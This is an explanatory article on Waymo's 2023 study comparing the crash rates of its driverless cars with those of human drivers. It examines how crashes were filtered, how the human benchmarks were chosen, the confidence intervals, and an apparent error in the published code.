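# Trent Victor and Waymo's comparison of driverless and human crash rates over 7.1 million miles

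## The study, its authors and its main results

Waymo is an American company that runs a taxi service with self-driving cars. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Data to Human Benchmarks*, published in December 2023, seven of its researchers compared the cars' crash record with that of human drivers in the same cities (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2023). Over 7.14 million miles with nobody at the wheel, the cars had 4 crashes in which someone reported an injury and 15 for which police filed, or probably filed, a report. The researchers calculated a rate of 0.6 injury crashes per million miles for Waymo and 2.80 for human drivers, a reduction of 80%. For police-reported crashes, the rates were 2.1 and 4.68, a reduction of 55%. At the human rates, there would have been about 20 injury crashes and 33 police-reported crashes over the same distance.

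Kristofer Kusano led the work. Trent Victor, who directs safety research at Waymo, is listed last, as the senior author usually is. Kusano and colleagues posted a preprint on 20 December 2023, and the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention* accepted a revised version in 2024. The preprint's figures were 85% and 57%, before the authors revised the injury count and the human rates. Later papers, such as *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), cite the revised figures.

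All seven authors worked for Waymo, so each had an interest in the result. They partly addressed this by taking their crashes from public reports, listing each one and printing the code for their confidence intervals. An outsider can therefore redo much of the arithmetic, though the mileage is Waymo's own figure. David Zuby, chief research officer of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body that insurers fund, reviewed the paper and a companion paper on human crash rates. He called them a "good-faith effort" with encouraging results, in a comment that Waymo (2023) printed in its announcement.

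### Driving with nobody at the wheel

"Rider-only" is Waymo's term for driving by its automated system with no human driver in the car or at remote controls. Engineers class the system as level 4 on the scale of the standards body SAE, which means that within set limits it does all of the driving and does not need a person to take over. Rider-only miles include those a car drives empty between riders.

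Kusano and colleagues leave out test drives with an employee behind the wheel because, when such a drive ends in a crash, it is hard to separate the system's contribution from the employee's. Many earlier comparisons relied mostly on these drives, since they used data from before 2020, when the driverless service began.

Waymo opened that service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, San Francisco in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2023, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*. The cities that opened earlier account for more of the study's mileage. Through the end of October 2023, the cars had driven 5.34 million miles in Phoenix, 1.76 million in San Francisco and 46,700 in Los Angeles, so three quarters of the study's miles come from Phoenix.

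In each city the cars ran day and night inside a fixed area, on streets with speed limits up to 50 mph and in parking lots. They drove in light rain and light fog, but not in thick fog, heavy rain or blowing sand. They also stayed off freeways, where Waymo still had an employee at the wheel at that time. The 80% figure therefore can't be extended to freeways or storms.

The service also changed a lot within those limits. It started around Chandler, a suburb of Phoenix, and by 2023 covered several cities in the Phoenix area and nearly all of San Francisco, with more than one model of car and many versions of the software. Kusano and colleagues pool all of this into one rate. They defend this by citing studies of airbags and electronic stability control that grouped different manufacturers' products over many years. Pooling is reasonable for judging a technology as a whole, but it makes the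 published rates averages over the service's history. The cars on the road in October 2023 may have been better or worse than those averages.

### Which crashes count

The crash data come from reports made under the Standing General Order (SGO), which the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, issued in 2021. The order requires companies to report crashes of automated vehicles on public roads if the automated system was on at any point from 30 seconds before the crash until its end. It covers crashes that involve any injury, death or property damage, however slight, including crashes that are only alleged. Companies do not have to report how far their cars have driven, so the authors could study only Waymo's cars, the only ones whose driverless mileage they had.

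Victor and his colleagues express their results in incidents per million miles (IPMM). Each vehicle involved in a crash counts as one incident, so a collision between two human drivers adds two to the human count. Waymo had 4 injury crashes over 7.14 million miles, a rate of 0.56 IPMM, which the authors round to 0.6.

They sort the crashes into three groups by outcome:

- An **any-property-damage-or-injury crash** is any crash that meets the SGO's threshold. This is the widest group, and it takes in scrapes that human drivers rarely report to anyone.
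- A **police-reported crash** is one for which police filed, or were likely to file, a report.
- An **any-injury-reported crash** is one in which at least one person reported an injury, however small.

The widest group holds 63 Waymo crashes, excluding those in which the car stood in a parking space or nothing touched it. Some of the 63 would hardly be called crashes in everyday speech. One car hit a cardboard box, another damaged a tyre in a pothole, and two scraped their undersides on the way into a parking lot. Waymo's rate in this group was 8.8 IPMM, against a human estimate of 9.67. Kusano and colleagues draw no conclusion from so small a gap, because nobody knows well how many such minor crashes human drivers have. They base the claim that Waymo's cars crash less on the two narrower groups.

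| | Phoenix | San Francisco | All three cities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rider-only miles (millions) | 5.34 | 1.76 | 7.14 |
| Police-reported crashes | 12 | 3 | 15 |
| Waymo rate / human rate (IPMM) | 2.2 / 4.31 | 1.7 / 5.86 | 2.1 / 4.68 |
| Any-injury-reported crashes | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Waymo rate / human rate (IPMM) | 0.6 / 1.81 | 0.6 / 5.82 | 0.6 / 2.80 |

Los Angeles has no column of its own because the cars had only one crash there, with no injury and no police report, and drove too few miles for that to mean much. Waymo's injury rate was about the same in San Francisco and Phoenix, but the reduction relative to human drivers was far larger in San Francisco (90%) than in Phoenix (69%). Nearly all of the difference comes from the human injury rate, which is more than three times as high in San Francisco. The headline result therefore depends as much on how the authors chose the human rates as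 on how Waymo's cars drove. The Phoenix injury result, taken alone, falls just short of statistical significance.

The 80% figure is based on only four injury crashes. In three, the worst reported injury was minor. The fourth report gives no severity, but its narrative mentions that someone went to hospital for treatment, and the authors counted it. In one of the four, the impact changed each vehicle's speed by less than 1 mph, so even a very slight collision can count as an injury crash. All four are also among the 15 police-reported crashes, so the two headline figures are not independent evidence. The authors warn that with counts this small, the rates may change as the cars drive more miles.

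### Trent Victor and the first million miles

Victor came to Waymo from research on human drivers. According to Swiss Re's profile *Trent Victor*, he was senior technical leader at the Volvo Cars Safety Centre and adjunct professor in driver behaviour at Chalmers, a technical university in Gothenburg, and held an adjunct post at the University of Iowa. At Waymo he is director of safety research and best practices. The job covers analysing collisions, their causes and the resulting injuries, and working with outside groups that write industry standards. He still held that post when the Autonomous Vehicle Technology Expo listed him as a speaker for June 2026 in Stuttgart.

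Ten months before the 7.1-million-mile comparison, Victor led a smaller study of Waymo's first million rider-only miles, a distance its cars had passed in January 2023. *Safety Performance of the Waymo Rider-Only Automated Driving System* (Victor, Kusano and colleagues, 2023) described all 20 contacts between a Waymo car and anything else. None led to a reported injury, and nine caused no damage. The Waymo car was standing still in 55% of the 20 contacts. None happened at an intersection or involved a pedestrian or cyclist.

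Only two of the 20 were serious enough to compare with NHTSA's national crash sample, which includes only crashes with a police report and at least one vehicle towed away. According to Waymo's *First Million Rider-Only Miles* (2023), the worse of the two happened when a driver looking at a phone rear-ended a Waymo car on the approach to a red light. In one of the least serious, the wind blew a plastic sign stand against a car.

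Victor and colleagues concluded from this record, together with earlier simulations and tests, that the system was already "successful at reducing injuries and fatalities". The million miles by themselves give that claim little support. At the human rate for Phoenix in the later study, 1.81 injury crashes per million miles, a million miles would pass without an injury crash about one time in six by chance alone. This would be much less likely at the San Francisco rate, but part of the driving was in Arizona. The million miles are even weaker evidence about deaths, because a passenger vehicle on American surface streets is in a fatal crash only about once in 45 million miles.

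The smaller study did propose a rule for later comparisons, which was to hold automated and human drivers to the same reporting requirements and count only events that human crash records would probably contain. The larger study applies that rule to seven times the mileage, including the first million miles. Its list of crashes includes 11 of the 20 contacts from the smaller study.

Victor has since spoken in public about how much such comparisons can prove, for example when discussing *Comparative Safety Performance of Autonomous- and Human Drivers* (Di Lillo, Gode and colleagues, 2023). That insurance study, with Victor as last author, compared liability claims against Waymo with claims against human drivers. Victor found it interesting that so few miles had been enough for statistical significance, and attributed this to Swiss Re's robust figures for human drivers and the cars' safety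 performance.

In December 2024, when a larger insurance study came out, the local television station NBC Bay Area raised with Victor the objection that driverless cars had still covered too few miles. He replied that this was a way of "putting doubt into people's minds" and that people needed scientifically sound evidence. His answer is fair for common outcomes such as damage claims, but not for deaths. The 2023 comparison, which Victor co-wrote, is more careful and makes no statement about serious or fatal injuries because the cars had driven too few miles.

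A third statement is a set of slides titled *Carefully managing risk as we scale*, made for the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency. The slides are undated but probably date from about 2024, because Victor cites the preprint's 85% and 57% in them and says the service has driven more than 10 million rider-only miles. The slide directly before the two percentages covers which crashes to include on each side to make a comparison valid.

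### A check on earlier predictions

Victor's slides also show where the crash comparison fits into Waymo's wider work on safety. The company builds a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe enough to use. Its overall goal is the "absence of unreasonable risk". Before new software goes out to the whole fleet, staff from many departments review its performance against targets they set in advance and make a recommendation to Waymo's Safety Board, which makes the final decision. After release, the company monitors how the cars perform on the road.

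Crashes can be counted only after release, so before then engineers have to predict them, mostly by simulation. One such study, which Kusano and colleagues cite, reconstructed the fatal crashes in Chandler and put Waymo's system in the place of the drivers. The system avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had set off the crash. When it replaced the other driver, it avoided 82% and made a further 10% less severe. Engineers can then use the count of real crashes to confirm or correct such predictions.

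The authors state that a lower crash rate than the general driving population's does not by itself show that risk is acceptably low. One reason is that a company deciding whether to put cars on the road can't use crashes that have not yet happened. A low overall rate can also include a high rate of one type of crash, and the study did not break its results down by type.

The choice of benchmark also matters, because the human average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Three years earlier, Victor and his co-authors had discussed this problem in *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (Webb, Smith and colleagues, 2020), and wanted a benchmark closer to a "nominal safe driver". In the slides, Victor describes one later solution, a computer model of a driver who is never impaired and never looks away from the danger. In each simulated conflict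 the model may brake, brake and steer left, or brake and steer right, and only the best of the three outcomes counts. Beating this model is harder than beating the average motorist, but the test is done in simulation.

Kusano and colleagues describe their result as "directional confirmation" of the predictions Waymo made before it removed the drivers. The wording has to be modest because they do not print the predicted crash rates next to the observed ones. Readers can see that the cars did better than the human benchmark, but not how accurate Waymo's predictions were.

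## Counting comparable crashes and choosing a human benchmark

Waymo has to report almost every contact that damages something, while most crashes between human drivers enter official records only if police write a report. To compare the two fairly, Kusano and colleagues limited Waymo's crashes to the kinds that police records also contain. They took human crash rates from those records and raised the injury rate to allow for crashes that police never hear about.

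### From 73 reported crashes to 4 with an injury

The authors started with the published SGO reports that Waymo filed for cars with no driver. Before February 2022 the company sometimes filed a second report instead of updating the first, so they dropped 11 duplicates. They also added two crashes that happened before the order took effect in July 2021 but would have met its terms, which brought the total to 73.

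| Group | Crashes | Can an outsider repeat the step? |
|---|---|---|
| All reported crashes | 73 | Yes |
| Waymo car in traffic and itself hit | 63 | Almost entirely |
| Of the 63: delta-V of at least 1 mph | 32 | No |
| Of the 63: police-reported | 15 | In part |
| Of the 63: any injury reported | 4 | Yes |

The first step excludes ten crashes. In eight of them, the Waymo car was stopped in a parking space or within 18 inches of the kerb. Police databases count parked vehicles separately, if at all, and a parked car's risk depends on how long it is parked rather than how far it drives. Applying the 18-inch test requires Waymo's sensor data and maps, but Victor and his colleagues found that the published narratives alone give nearly the same result.

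In the other two crashes, nothing touched the Waymo car. In one, two human-driven cars collided behind it, and in the other, a fire engine steering around it allegedly struck a third vehicle. Police records generally leave out drivers whose cars weren't hit, so excluding these two crashes treats Waymo and human drivers alike. It also means the comparison would miss crashes that a car caused without being touched.

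The next group depends on delta-V, the change in a vehicle's speed caused by the impact. The authors estimated it with a collision model that uses the vehicles' masses and the motion recorded by Waymo's sensors. They excluded crashes in which neither vehicle's delta-V reached 1 mph, leaving 32. Outsiders can't check this step. The appendix also contradicts itself on two crashes, one with a closing gate and one in which a wheel dropped off the edge of a dug-up road. Its text includes both in the group, but its table excludes them, as does the count of 32.

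The 15 police-reported crashes come from the 63, not from the 32, and four of them had a delta-V below 1 mph. Ten have a "Yes" in the SGO field that asks whether police are investigating. The paper also counts two marked "Unknown" and two marked "No", because Waymo's internal records pointed to a police report, and one from before the order. An outsider using only the public field would count 10 crashes and calculate a reduction of about 70%, larger than the 55% Waymo reported using its private records.

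IIHS researchers later approached the same problem using only public data. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh and colleagues (2026) judged from each crash narrative whether a reasonable person would have called the police. According to IIHS, 22% of 736 crashes from several companies met that test, close to Waymo's 15 out of 73 (21%).

### Police records from the same counties

The human crash rates come from a companion paper, *Benchmarks for Retrospective Automated Driving System Crash Rate Analysis* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2023). It used 2022 police records for San Francisco, Los Angeles County and Maricopa County, which contains Phoenix. All six authors worked for Waymo, and five also wrote the crash comparison, so Waymo staff produced both the driverless and the human rates. However, the crash records and mileage estimates are public.

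To match Waymo's service, the researchers counted only passenger vehicles in traffic on surface streets (roads other than freeways). They divided the number of these vehicles in crashes by the total miles such vehicles drove on those streets. In San Francisco, police recorded 5,049 crashed vehicles over 862 million miles, or 5.86 incidents per million miles (IPMM).

Including freeways sharply lowers San Francisco's human crash rate, to 4.39 incidents per million miles, because freeways have fewer crashes per mile. A benchmark that included them would have made human drivers look safer than they are on the streets Waymo uses.

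The human benchmark is still only a rough match for Waymo's driving. Maricopa County is much larger than the area Waymo served around Phoenix. In California, the researchers excluded every state highway to remove the freeways, which also removed some slower roads. They also had to estimate passenger vehicles' share of the miles from statewide figures.

### Adjusting for unreported injuries

In a 2023 report for NHTSA, Lawrence Blincoe and colleagues estimated that police have no record of 32% of injury crashes. Dividing San Francisco's recorded rate of 3.98 IPMM by 0.68 to correct for this gives about 5.85. Scanlon and colleagues get 5.82 because they assume that police record every fatal crash, so they adjust only the nonfatal ones. Their method raises Phoenix's rate from 1.24 to 1.81 and Los Angeles's from 1.54 to 2.26.

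Waymo's four injury crashes get no such increase, because the company must report every injury it learns of. Without the adjustment, the combined human rate would be about 1.9 per million miles, and the reduction would be about 71% instead of 80%.

The 32% is a national estimate that relies partly on a telephone survey and on data more than a decade old. IIHS gives a similar, more recent figure of one third for unreported injury crashes, according to Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026), although the two figures may not be independent. The true share could be higher in San Francisco. When the city's health department compared hospital and police records in 2017, it found no police report for 39% of the vehicle occupants with severe injuries, even though severe injuries ought to be the most likely to be reported.

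Victor and his colleagues do not adjust the figures for police-reported crashes, since the Waymo and human counts both include only crashes that police dealt with. They think this comparison probably makes Waymo look worse than it should. They count a Waymo crash even if police only seemed likely to file a report, while the human count may miss some crashes because California does not require local police to send the state their reports of crashes without injuries.

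### Combining the cities

Waymo drove different distances in the three cities, so the authors weight each human rate by Waymo's miles there. For injury crashes the sum is

(5.34 × 1.81 + 1.76 × 5.82 + 0.05 × 2.26) / 7.14 = 2.80 IPMM.

Human drivers would be expected to have about 20 injury crashes over the same miles, including 10.2 in San Francisco and 9.7 in Phoenix. San Francisco supplied a quarter of the miles but half of the expected crashes. An error in San Francisco's human crash rate would therefore distort the 80% figure more than the city's share of the miles suggests.

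Uber's crash record offers a partial check on the police records. Chen and Shladover (2024), in *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems*, analysed the crashes Uber reported to a California regulator for its San Francisco trips in 2020. Someone alleged an injury in 518 of them over 139 million miles, or 3.7 per million miles, which is close to the 3.98 in the police records before adjustment.

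The check has limits, because 2020 was a pandemic year and ride-hailing drivers are younger than average and work long hours. It still suggests that San Francisco's high injury rate is real and not a result of how police record crashes, but it doesn't confirm the further increase from 3.98 to 5.82.

### Two faulty comparisons

Kusano and colleagues illustrate one common mistake with two drivers who each travel 100 miles and then collide with each other. There has been one crash in 200 miles of driving, or 0.5 per 100 miles. But each driver has crashed once in 100 miles, so the crashed-vehicle rate is 1 per 100 miles. If an automated car also travels 100 miles and crashes once, its rate is the same as each human driver's, but comparing it with the crash rate of 0.5 makes it look twice as high.

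Crashes per mile is a sensible measure of how many collisions a road network produces, but comparing it with a single fleet's record is a mistake, because that record counts every collision involving one of the fleet's cars. An average police-reported crash in the United States involves 1.78 vehicles, so the mistake would shrink Waymo's 55% reduction in police-reported crashes to roughly 20%. Scanlon and colleagues found it in six earlier publications. They also found that one reviewer, Richard Young, had argued in 2021 that the crashed-vehicle rate was the improper one, but without giving a reason.

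A second mistake is to count every crash, however minor, on Waymo's side but only police-reported crashes on the human side. Waymo's cars had 29 crashes in San Francisco, or 16.5 per million miles, but only three were police-reported. The national rate of police-reported crashes for human drivers on surface streets is 4.10 per million miles. Comparing these rates makes Waymo's cars look four times as likely to crash as human drivers.

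According to Kusano and colleagues, this mismatch led Missy Cummings, a professor at George Mason University, to calculate a crash rate for self-driving cars four times the human rate in her 2024 paper, *Assessing Readiness of Self-Driving Vehicles*. Scanlon and colleagues add that she counted human crashes instead of crashed vehicles and left out fatal crashes. She also used national figures, although the self-driving cars operate in only a few cities.

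Cummings does not appear to have answered these criticisms in print. In later research on where self-driving cars need to improve, she found that they brake for no real obstacle ("phantom braking") and have trouble coping with the way people drive, according to Land Line's *Self-driving vehicles not ready for prime time, study suggests* (2025). She linked both problems to a relatively high number of crashes.

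Faults like these matter whatever the human crash rate is. They are also a reason to track minor crashes, since a car that brakes for no reason may be hit from behind several times before anyone calls the police.

### Why the property-damage result is inconclusive

The obvious remedy is to include minor crashes in both counts, but estimates of how often human drivers have them vary widely. Blincoe and colleagues estimated that 60% of crashes causing only property damage go unreported, so the recorded number has to be multiplied by about 2.5. In 2016, Myra Blanco and colleagues at the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute used a study that recorded ordinary people's driving with cameras and sensors, and put the share at 84%, which means multiplying by 6.25. In San Francisco, the first estimate gives a human rate of 10.5 IPMM for any property damage or injury, and the second gives 17.6.

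Uber's reports give a rate of 15.5. In 2023, Carol Flannagan and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a far higher rate, 64.9, based on 5.6 million miles driven by ride-hailing drivers in the city. General Motors and its driverless-car company Cruise supported the work, and Cruise's *Human ridehail crash rate benchmark* presents the result as the main benchmark for the company's driverless fleet.

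| Source of the human rate | San Francisco rate (IPMM) | Waymo's 16.5 IPMM is |
|---|---|---|
| Police records, Blincoe's adjustment | 10.5 | 57% higher |
| Uber's reports | 15.5 | 6% higher |
| Police records, Blanco's adjustment | 17.6 | 6% lower |
| Flannagan and colleagues | 64.9 | 75% lower |

None of the four is clearly the right benchmark. Uber's drivers may not tell the company about every minor crash, so its rate of 15.5 crashes per million miles is probably too low. Chen and Shladover counted 14 Waymo crashes in just under a million miles, or 14.1 per million, slightly below Uber's rate. They concluded that the sample was too small to tell which was safer.

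Flannagan and colleagues combined two overlapping fleets, one with 36.2 crashes per million miles and the other with 50.5, and got 64.9, a rate higher than either. That could be right if each fleet's records missed crashes that the other's caught. But Chen and Shladover suspect that the method counted some crashes twice, and they object that Flannagan and colleagues chose the higher of two possible rates for the city. Kusano and colleagues say that studies of this type probably include contacts that damaged nothing and that Waymo would not have to report.

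Victor and his colleagues changed their main human benchmark between versions, while Waymo's count stayed at 63 crashes. In the preprint, they used Blanco's adjustment because studies with cameras had found many more crashes than Blincoe's figures implied. This gave a combined human rate of 21.2 incidents per million miles, and Waymo's rate was 58% lower. In the final version, they used Blincoe's adjustment, which gave a human rate of 9.67. Waymo's rate was only 9% lower than that, and the difference was not statistically significant. In San Francisco, Waymo went from 8% below the human rate to 57% above it, though neither difference was significant.

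The San Francisco figure has another weakness. In Maricopa County, 72% of police-reported crashes caused no injury, compared with only 33% in San Francisco. Crashes in a dense city may injure people more often, or many reports of minor crashes may never have reached the state database. If San Francisco had the same mix as Maricopa County, its benchmark would be around 30 IPMM with Blincoe's adjustment, and Waymo's rate would be little more than half that.

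The sources also define a crash differently. The SGO has no lower limit on damage, and the telephone survey behind Blincoe's estimate let respondents decide what counted. A light knock that would leave no mark on an ordinary car can also damage an expensive sensor on a Waymo car.

Excluding Waymo's crashes with a delta-V below 1 mph lowers its rate from 8.8 to 4.5 IPMM, less than half the human rate. But this removes the lightest crashes from Waymo's side only, because human crash records rarely have enough information to calculate delta-V. Waymo still doesn't compare these crashes with those of human drivers, and they make up 45% of the crashes it reports in its later data.

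For all these reasons, the authors call the result for this group inconclusive. Matching the reporting rules removes the apparent fourfold difference, but it doesn't show that Waymo's cars have fewer scrapes than human drivers do in San Francisco. The makers of the competing benchmarks have since worked together on standards. *RAVE checklist* (Scanlon, Teoh and colleagues, 2025), whose authors include both Flannagan and Victor, gives recommendations for studies of this kind.

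### Differences that remain

Scanlon and colleagues could match Waymo's driving to human driving only by place, road type and vehicle type, because the mileage data contain nothing else. They could not adjust for how often Waymo's cars drive empty. When an empty car crashes, only people outside it can be hurt, while a human-driven car always has at least one person inside. Part of the 80% reduction may therefore come from cars having no one inside rather than from better driving. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* lists this among three pitfalls in such data that have a measurable effect. It affects the 55% reduction less, because police also report crashes in which nobody is hurt.

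Kusano and colleagues reply that they are studying what happens when Waymo's driving replaces human driving, and that empty miles are part of Waymo's driving. This is a fair reason to include empty miles when measuring injury crashes per mile, but a less convincing one when measuring how well the cars drive. They also don't address the fact that private motorists don't drive empty miles between passengers.

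The age of the cars probably also favours Waymo. Its fleet consists of recent models, while the human benchmark covers passenger vehicles of every age, including many with weaker crash protection and no automatic braking. Scanlon and colleagues suggest that later studies use newer cars with the latest safety features as a stricter benchmark.

Differences in routes and hours could raise or lower the driverless cars' crash rate relative to the human benchmark. A taxi service probably spends more time than the average motorist in busy districts, where there are more cars and pedestrians to hit. It may also drive more at night. Chen and Shladover think night driving gave the driverless cars in San Francisco an advantage, because the streets were emptier.

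Leaving chance aside, these differences could explain the whole injury result only if human drivers with the same routes, hours and cars had a rate of about 0.56 IPMM. That is less than half the national rate, even before any adjustment for unreported crashes. Smaller errors are plausible and could change the 80% reduction by several percentage points. Waymo's researchers have since filled some of the gaps. Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues, in *From Stoplights to On-Ramps*, added benchmarks for freeways, and Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, in *High-resolution urban fatal crash rate benchmarks for automated driving system assessment*, took time into account for fatal crashes in 50 urban areas.

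## Calculating the reductions and their confidence intervals

Kusano and colleagues divide Waymo's crash rate by the human crash rate to get the rate ratio. For injury crashes in all three cities, 0.56 divided by 2.80 is 0.20, and subtracting this from 1 gives the 80% reduction. A ratio of 1 would mean no difference, and a ratio above 1 would mean that Waymo's cars crashed more often.

The 80% reduction is based on only 4 injury crashes, so one more or one fewer would have changed it to 75% or 85%. Because luck matters a good deal with so few crashes, the authors calculate a 95% confidence interval for every ratio.

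### Intervals for rare crashes

A fleet with a constant risk of crashing will still have more crashes in some months than in others. If the crashes are independent of each other, the Poisson distribution gives the probability of each possible count. A confidence interval is the range of underlying rates that could plausibly have produced the observed count. If researchers repeated the study many times, at least 95% of their 95% confidence intervals would contain the true rate.

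For a single crash rate, the authors use the exact Poisson method. With n crashes in m million miles, the limits are

lower limit = G(α/2, n) / m

upper limit = G(1 − α/2, n + 1) / m

Here α is the accepted risk that the interval misses the true rate, so α is 0.05 for a 95% interval. G(p, n) is the value below which a fraction p of a gamma distribution with shape n and scale 1 lies.

For three crashes, G gives 0.62 and 8.77. The chance of three or more crashes is 2.5% if the expected number over the distance is 0.62, and the chance of three or fewer is 2.5% if the expected number is 8.77. Three observed crashes are therefore compatible with any expected number between the two, a fourteenfold range.

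For the ratio of two rates, the authors use a method that the statistician Wayne Nelson published in 1970:

lower limit = (s/t) × B(α/2, Y, X + 1)

upper limit = (s/t) × B(1 − α/2, Y + 1, X)

Y is the number of Waymo crashes in t miles, X is the number of crashed human-driven vehicles in s miles, and B gives the same kind of point for the beta prime distribution. The method pools all the crashed vehicles and calculates Waymo's share of them. If the two crash rates were equal, that share would match Waymo's share of the miles, apart from chance variation. Limits on the share can be converted into limits on the ratio of the two rates.

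Nelson's method also works when there are no crashes. In Los Angeles, Waymo's cars had no injury crashes in 46,700 miles, and the confidence interval for the ratio of their crash rate to the human rate runs from 0 to 32.8. With so few miles, the data are compatible with a crash rate of zero or one 30 times the human rate.

The human counts are so large that they add almost no chance variation to the comparison. For injury crashes, the authors' code uses about 45,000 crashed vehicles in Phoenix and 5,000 in San Francisco. Dividing the exact Poisson limits for Waymo's rate by the human rate therefore gives almost the same limits as Nelson's method, which makes Nelson's limits easy to check by hand.

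### The printed results

These are the ratios in the final version, with the intervals that Kusano and colleagues label as 95%:

| | Phoenix | San Francisco | All locations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any-injury-reported | 0.31 (0.05 to 1.01) | 0.10 (0.001 to 0.62) | 0.20 (0.04 to 0.56) |
| Police-reported | 0.52 (0.24 to 0.97) | 0.29 (0.05 to 0.95) | 0.45 (0.23 to 0.78) |

According to the printed confidence intervals, the overall reduction could be from 44% to 96% for injury crashes and from 22% to 77% for police-reported crashes. The data are good evidence that Waymo's crash rates were lower than the human benchmark, but the size of the difference is much less certain.

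The authors call a difference statistically significant if the interval does not contain 1, the value for no difference. Five of the six ratios meet this criterion. The exception is the injury ratio in Phoenix, whose interval has an upper limit of 1.01.

The abstract also gives the injury result as a ratio, with a human crash rate five times Waymo's. The uncertainty looks even larger in this form because the printed interval runs from about 1.8 to 25 times.

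The authors wrote in the preprint that Waymo's system reduced injury crashes by 76% to 90%. That range is the spread of the best estimates across different places and benchmarks, not a confidence interval. The preprint's confidence interval for all locations ran from 51% to 98%.

### An error in the published code

The Phoenix injury interval doesn't follow from the authors' own formula. Waymo had three injury crashes there in 5.343 million miles, and the human rate was 1.81 per million miles. The calculation takes two steps:

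- Dividing the exact limits for three crashes, 0.62 and 8.77, by 5.343 gives a Waymo rate between 0.116 and 1.641 per million miles.
- Dividing these rates by 1.81 gives a ratio between 0.06 and 0.91.

The printed interval, 0.05 to 1.01, is wider than a 95% interval because the Python code in Kusano and colleagues' appendix halves α twice when Waymo has at least one crash. The function first reduces α from 0.05 to 0.025, with a comment that this is for a two-sided test, and then uses α/2 to calculate the limits. Each tail gets 1.25% instead of 2.5%, so the printed ratio intervals are 97.5% intervals.

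This determines whether the interval for Phoenix injuries excludes 1. At the human rate, Waymo's cars would have had 9.67 injury crashes there, and the probability of three or fewer is 1.31%. A 95% interval would exclude 1, because the probability is below 2.5%. But the code in effect uses a threshold of 1.25%, so its interval just includes 1.

The appendix also includes test cases, but they can't detect the error because they compare the function's output with the ratios and intervals printed in the paper, which came from the same calculation.

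The authors noticed that their ratio intervals were wide. They attributed this to Nelson's method, which they said may be more conservative because it can handle a count of zero. They also tried a different method for the national benchmarks, simulating values to reflect the sampling error in the national crash data. This gave narrower intervals, which they took as another sign that Nelson's method was conservative. But with human counts this large, Nelson's method should add very little width, and the second halving is enough to explain the difference between the printed intervals and the hand calculation.

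The paper's intervals for single rates mostly don't have this problem. For the 12 police-reported crashes in Phoenix, for example, the authors give 1.2 to 3.9 per million miles, which are the correct 95% limits.

Recalculating the six ratios from the published counts and rates, with α halved only once, gives these 95% intervals:

| | Phoenix | San Francisco | All locations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any-injury-reported | 0.06 to 0.91 | 0.002 to 0.55 | 0.05 to 0.51 |
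| Police-reported | 0.27 to 0.91 | 0.06 to 0.85 | 0.25 to 0.74 |

The best estimates stay the same and the intervals become a little narrower. The interval for the overall reduction in injury crashes is now 49% to 95%, and all six differences are significant. The injury reduction in Phoenix is significant but imprecise, with an interval of 9% to 94%.

The correction also makes one result unfavorable to Waymo statistically significant. In San Francisco, Waymo's rate of crashes with any property damage or injury was 1.57 times the main human benchmark, based on 29 Waymo crashes. Kusano and colleagues give an interval from 0.99 to 2.37, but a true 95% interval is about 1.05 to 2.26, which excludes a ratio of 1.

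Given how doubtful that benchmark is, this is weak evidence that the cars have more scrapes than human drivers. The difference would no longer be significant if the human rate were 11.1 per million miles instead of 10.5. But the authors' description of the difference as non-significant depends on the coding error. Correcting the error doesn't change whether any other comparison in the paper is significant. Since one of the two changes helps Waymo and the other hurts it, the error looks like an ordinary slip.

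The authors do not appear to have corrected the error. The same function is in the July 2024 revision and in the final version of October 2024, and the preprint's intervals have the same excess width. On its Safety Impact Data Hub, a website with regularly updated crash comparisons, Waymo states that its 95% intervals use the same methods as the original study. In the hub's release notes, Waymo (2025) summarises six releases between September 2024 and September 2025 without mentioning a change to the intervals. It is unclear whether the hub runs the same code.

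The final version has a separate mistake in the table of Waymo's own rates. It lists the upper limit for injury crashes in Phoenix as 3.2 per million miles, but by the paper's formula it should be 8.77 divided by 5.343, or 1.6. The correct limit for San Francisco is 3.2, so someone may have copied it into the wrong column. The mistake doesn't affect the ratios.

### From 85% to 80%

The headline figures changed twice after the preprint:

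| Version | Injury crashes | Injury reduction | Police-reported reduction | Phoenix injury ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 December 2023 | 3 | 85% | 57% | 0.19 (0.02 to 0.81) |
| 24 July 2024 | 3 | 85% | 55% | 0.21 (0.02 to 0.84) |
| 24 October 2024 | 4 | 80% | 55% | 0.31 (0.05 to 1.01) |

In July the authors updated the human rates. The combined rate of police-reported crashes fell from about 4.85 to 4.68 per million miles, which lowered the reduction for those crashes from 57% to 55%. The combined injury rate rose only from 2.78 to 2.80, too little to change the 85% reduction.

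In October they added a Phoenix crash, number 30270-6149 in the federal data, to the injury crashes. Someone went to hospital after it, although the field for the worst injury contains "Unknown". The study already included it as a police-reported crash, so only the injury count changed, from 3 to 4.

The earlier versions were inconsistent about this crash. In both, the authors wrote that they counted every crash as an injury crash unless the field contained "No Injuries Reported". By that rule, "Unknown" should have counted as an injury crash, but they listed 30270-6149 as having no injury.

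The final version has a clearer rule. It counts an "Unknown" if the written account mentions an injury, but not if the information is missing, for instance because the other driver left without exchanging details. Kusano and colleagues justify the exclusion by pointing out that the human crash records also leave out cases with missing data.

The new rule raised Waymo's injury rate from 0.41 to 0.56 per million miles. Together with the coding error, it made the Phoenix reduction no longer statistically significant in the printed results. With a true 95% interval, the reduction would have been significant both before and after the rule change.

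Waymo made the same change to its data hub on 24 October 2024, the day the final version appeared. From then on, staff reviewed cases by hand and counted injuries of unknown severity if the case material mentioned them. The hub's rates used the new rule immediately, but the downloadable list of crashes still used the old one and missed eight injury crashes. Waymo corrected the list in January 2025.

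Some of Waymo's public material gives older figures, which show a stronger result than the one the journal accepted. Waymo's December 2023 announcement gave the preprint's 85% and 57%. In June 2026, the company's research page for the study still had the July 2024 abstract, with an 85% reduction and a statement that the injury result was significant in Phoenix. In late August 2026, the page still gave Waymo's injury rate as 0.41.

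### Without the adjustment for unreported injuries

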